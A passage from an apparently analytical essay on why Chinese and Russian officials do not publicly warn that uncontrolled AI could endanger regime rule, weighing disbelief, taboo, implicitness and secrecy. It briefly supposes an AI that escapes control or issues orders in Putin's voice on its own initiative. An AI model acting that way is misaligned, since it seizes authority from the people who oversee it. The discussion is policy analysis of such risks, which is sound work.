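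One American argument would strengthen that fear. AEI's *Our AI Race with China* quotes the writer Cameron Berg's claim that AI is bound to subvert communism. Berg argues that even censored Chinese chatbots stray from the Party's line, and that uncensored American models inside China would act as a private tutor in open inquiry for every user. Like Musk, he thinks AI could undo the Party, but he thinks it would do so by answering questions as its makers intended. A Party official who believed him would tighten the content tests and keep American models out.

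The last two objections have more support than the first. Both would encourage a government to build AI faster, because it would fear other people's AI and trust its own. Building faster could make loss of control more likely, but only leaders who already accepted that uncontrolled AI endangers their rule would count this as a threat to it.

### The same argument in Russia

Russian doctrine protects no ruling party, so the first step needs different wording. An official who wanted to warn that a machine might displace the president could call it a threat to the constitutional order, since Article 3 of the constitution forbids anyone from seizing power. "Sovereignty" fits poorly because an escaped AI is not a foreign power, though officials could blame the country that built it.

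The third step may even be easier to satisfy in Russia, because so much depends on one man. An AI might only have to come between the president and the people who carry out his orders, rather than defeat a party with members in every town. The fake Putin of December 2023 did what its maker wanted, but a system that issued orders in his voice on its own initiative would threaten his position directly.

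None of the Russian strategies, laws and speeches in the previous two sections contains this warning. When Putin discussed an AI president, he asked whether a machine would be good at the job. Russian generals or scholars may have gone further. Wu (2025), a lecturer at Ningxia University in China, lists three effects of Russia's military programmes on security: a deeper arms race with the United States and NATO, a greater risk of accidental war, and damage to the ethics of war, partly because it becomes harder to say who is responsible for starting a war. A president could lose office over an accidental war, but Wu describes harm to relations between states and to civilians.

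### Four explanations for the silence

Officials don't make this argument, even though it may be sound for a powerful enough AI. Each possible explanation for this leads us to expect different evidence.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Officials ignore runaway AI or dismiss it as fiction | Leaders warn of it and ask for safeguards |
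| A taboo on showing the regime as vulnerable | Officials avoid suggesting that the regime could fall | Officials openly describe threats to the regime |
| The point is already implied | Officials leave the regime unmentioned when its stake is obvious | Officials mention its stake even when it is obvious |
| Secrecy | Internal papers, leaks, safeguards that nobody explains | Very little that is public |

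Chinese leaders seem to accept that humans could lose control of AI but to think the risk is distant. Xi asked governments in July 2026 to forestall loss of control, and TC260 has described an AI that seizes control from humans, so complete disbelief is unlikely. If leaders think the risk is distant, that would explain why they speak about it in general terms while the compulsory tests still mostly cover what chatbots say. In Russia, Putin has said that nobody knows how superintelligence will turn out, so he, at least, does not completely dismiss the risk.

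The claim that there is a general taboo is even harder to defend. Chinese officials constantly describe threats to Party rule, and the 2025 white paper warns of colour revolutions. AI is also open to criticism. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that some academics, engineers and media commentators openly question whether AI will deliver the promised growth, and that the leadership increasingly takes their concerns into account.

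It is more plausible that there is a narrower taboo against warning that the Party might fall to a technology it promoted. Such a warning would make the Party look careless, whereas warnings about hostile forces make it look vigilant and justify its security agencies. Some of the academic writing fits this. Zhang and Xu discuss regime change in other countries, and Weng imagines the collapse of society without mentioning its government. But neither detail proves that the writers were holding back. Zhang and Xu also say openly that AI threatens China's own ideological security, and Weng's interest in later generations would lead him to write about humanity anyway.

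Chinese officials rarely leave the Party's position implicit. The study guide to the Third Plenum, for instance, mentions the Party's ruling status in its answer on foreign infiltration but not in its answer on AI. Officials may think that a danger to all humanity obviously includes the Party, which is reasonable for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but this is a less convincing explanation for the omission given how explicit they usually are.

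Secrecy could explain the public silence, but this is almost impossible to test because secrecy would produce silence whatever leaders think. A paper on AI and the survival of the regime could be circulating in the Party's internal channels now. Musk's story is the nearest thing to a public trace of such a discussion, and it is a visitor's account of his own side of the conversation. The secrecy explanation would be more useful if there were also unexplained safeguards, such as an order for data centres to install shut-off equipment under the direct control of a Party body.

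Much of the silence may simply reflect that officials usually write about dangers their own agency handles. The Ministry of State Security catches spies, so its minister writes about enemies. The CAC approves chatbots, so it writes rules on content. No Chinese agency yet has the specific job of stopping an AI that resists its operators, so none has a budget to defend by explaining what such a system would do to the Party. If this explanation is right, the argument could enter official writing fairly soon after an agency gets that job.
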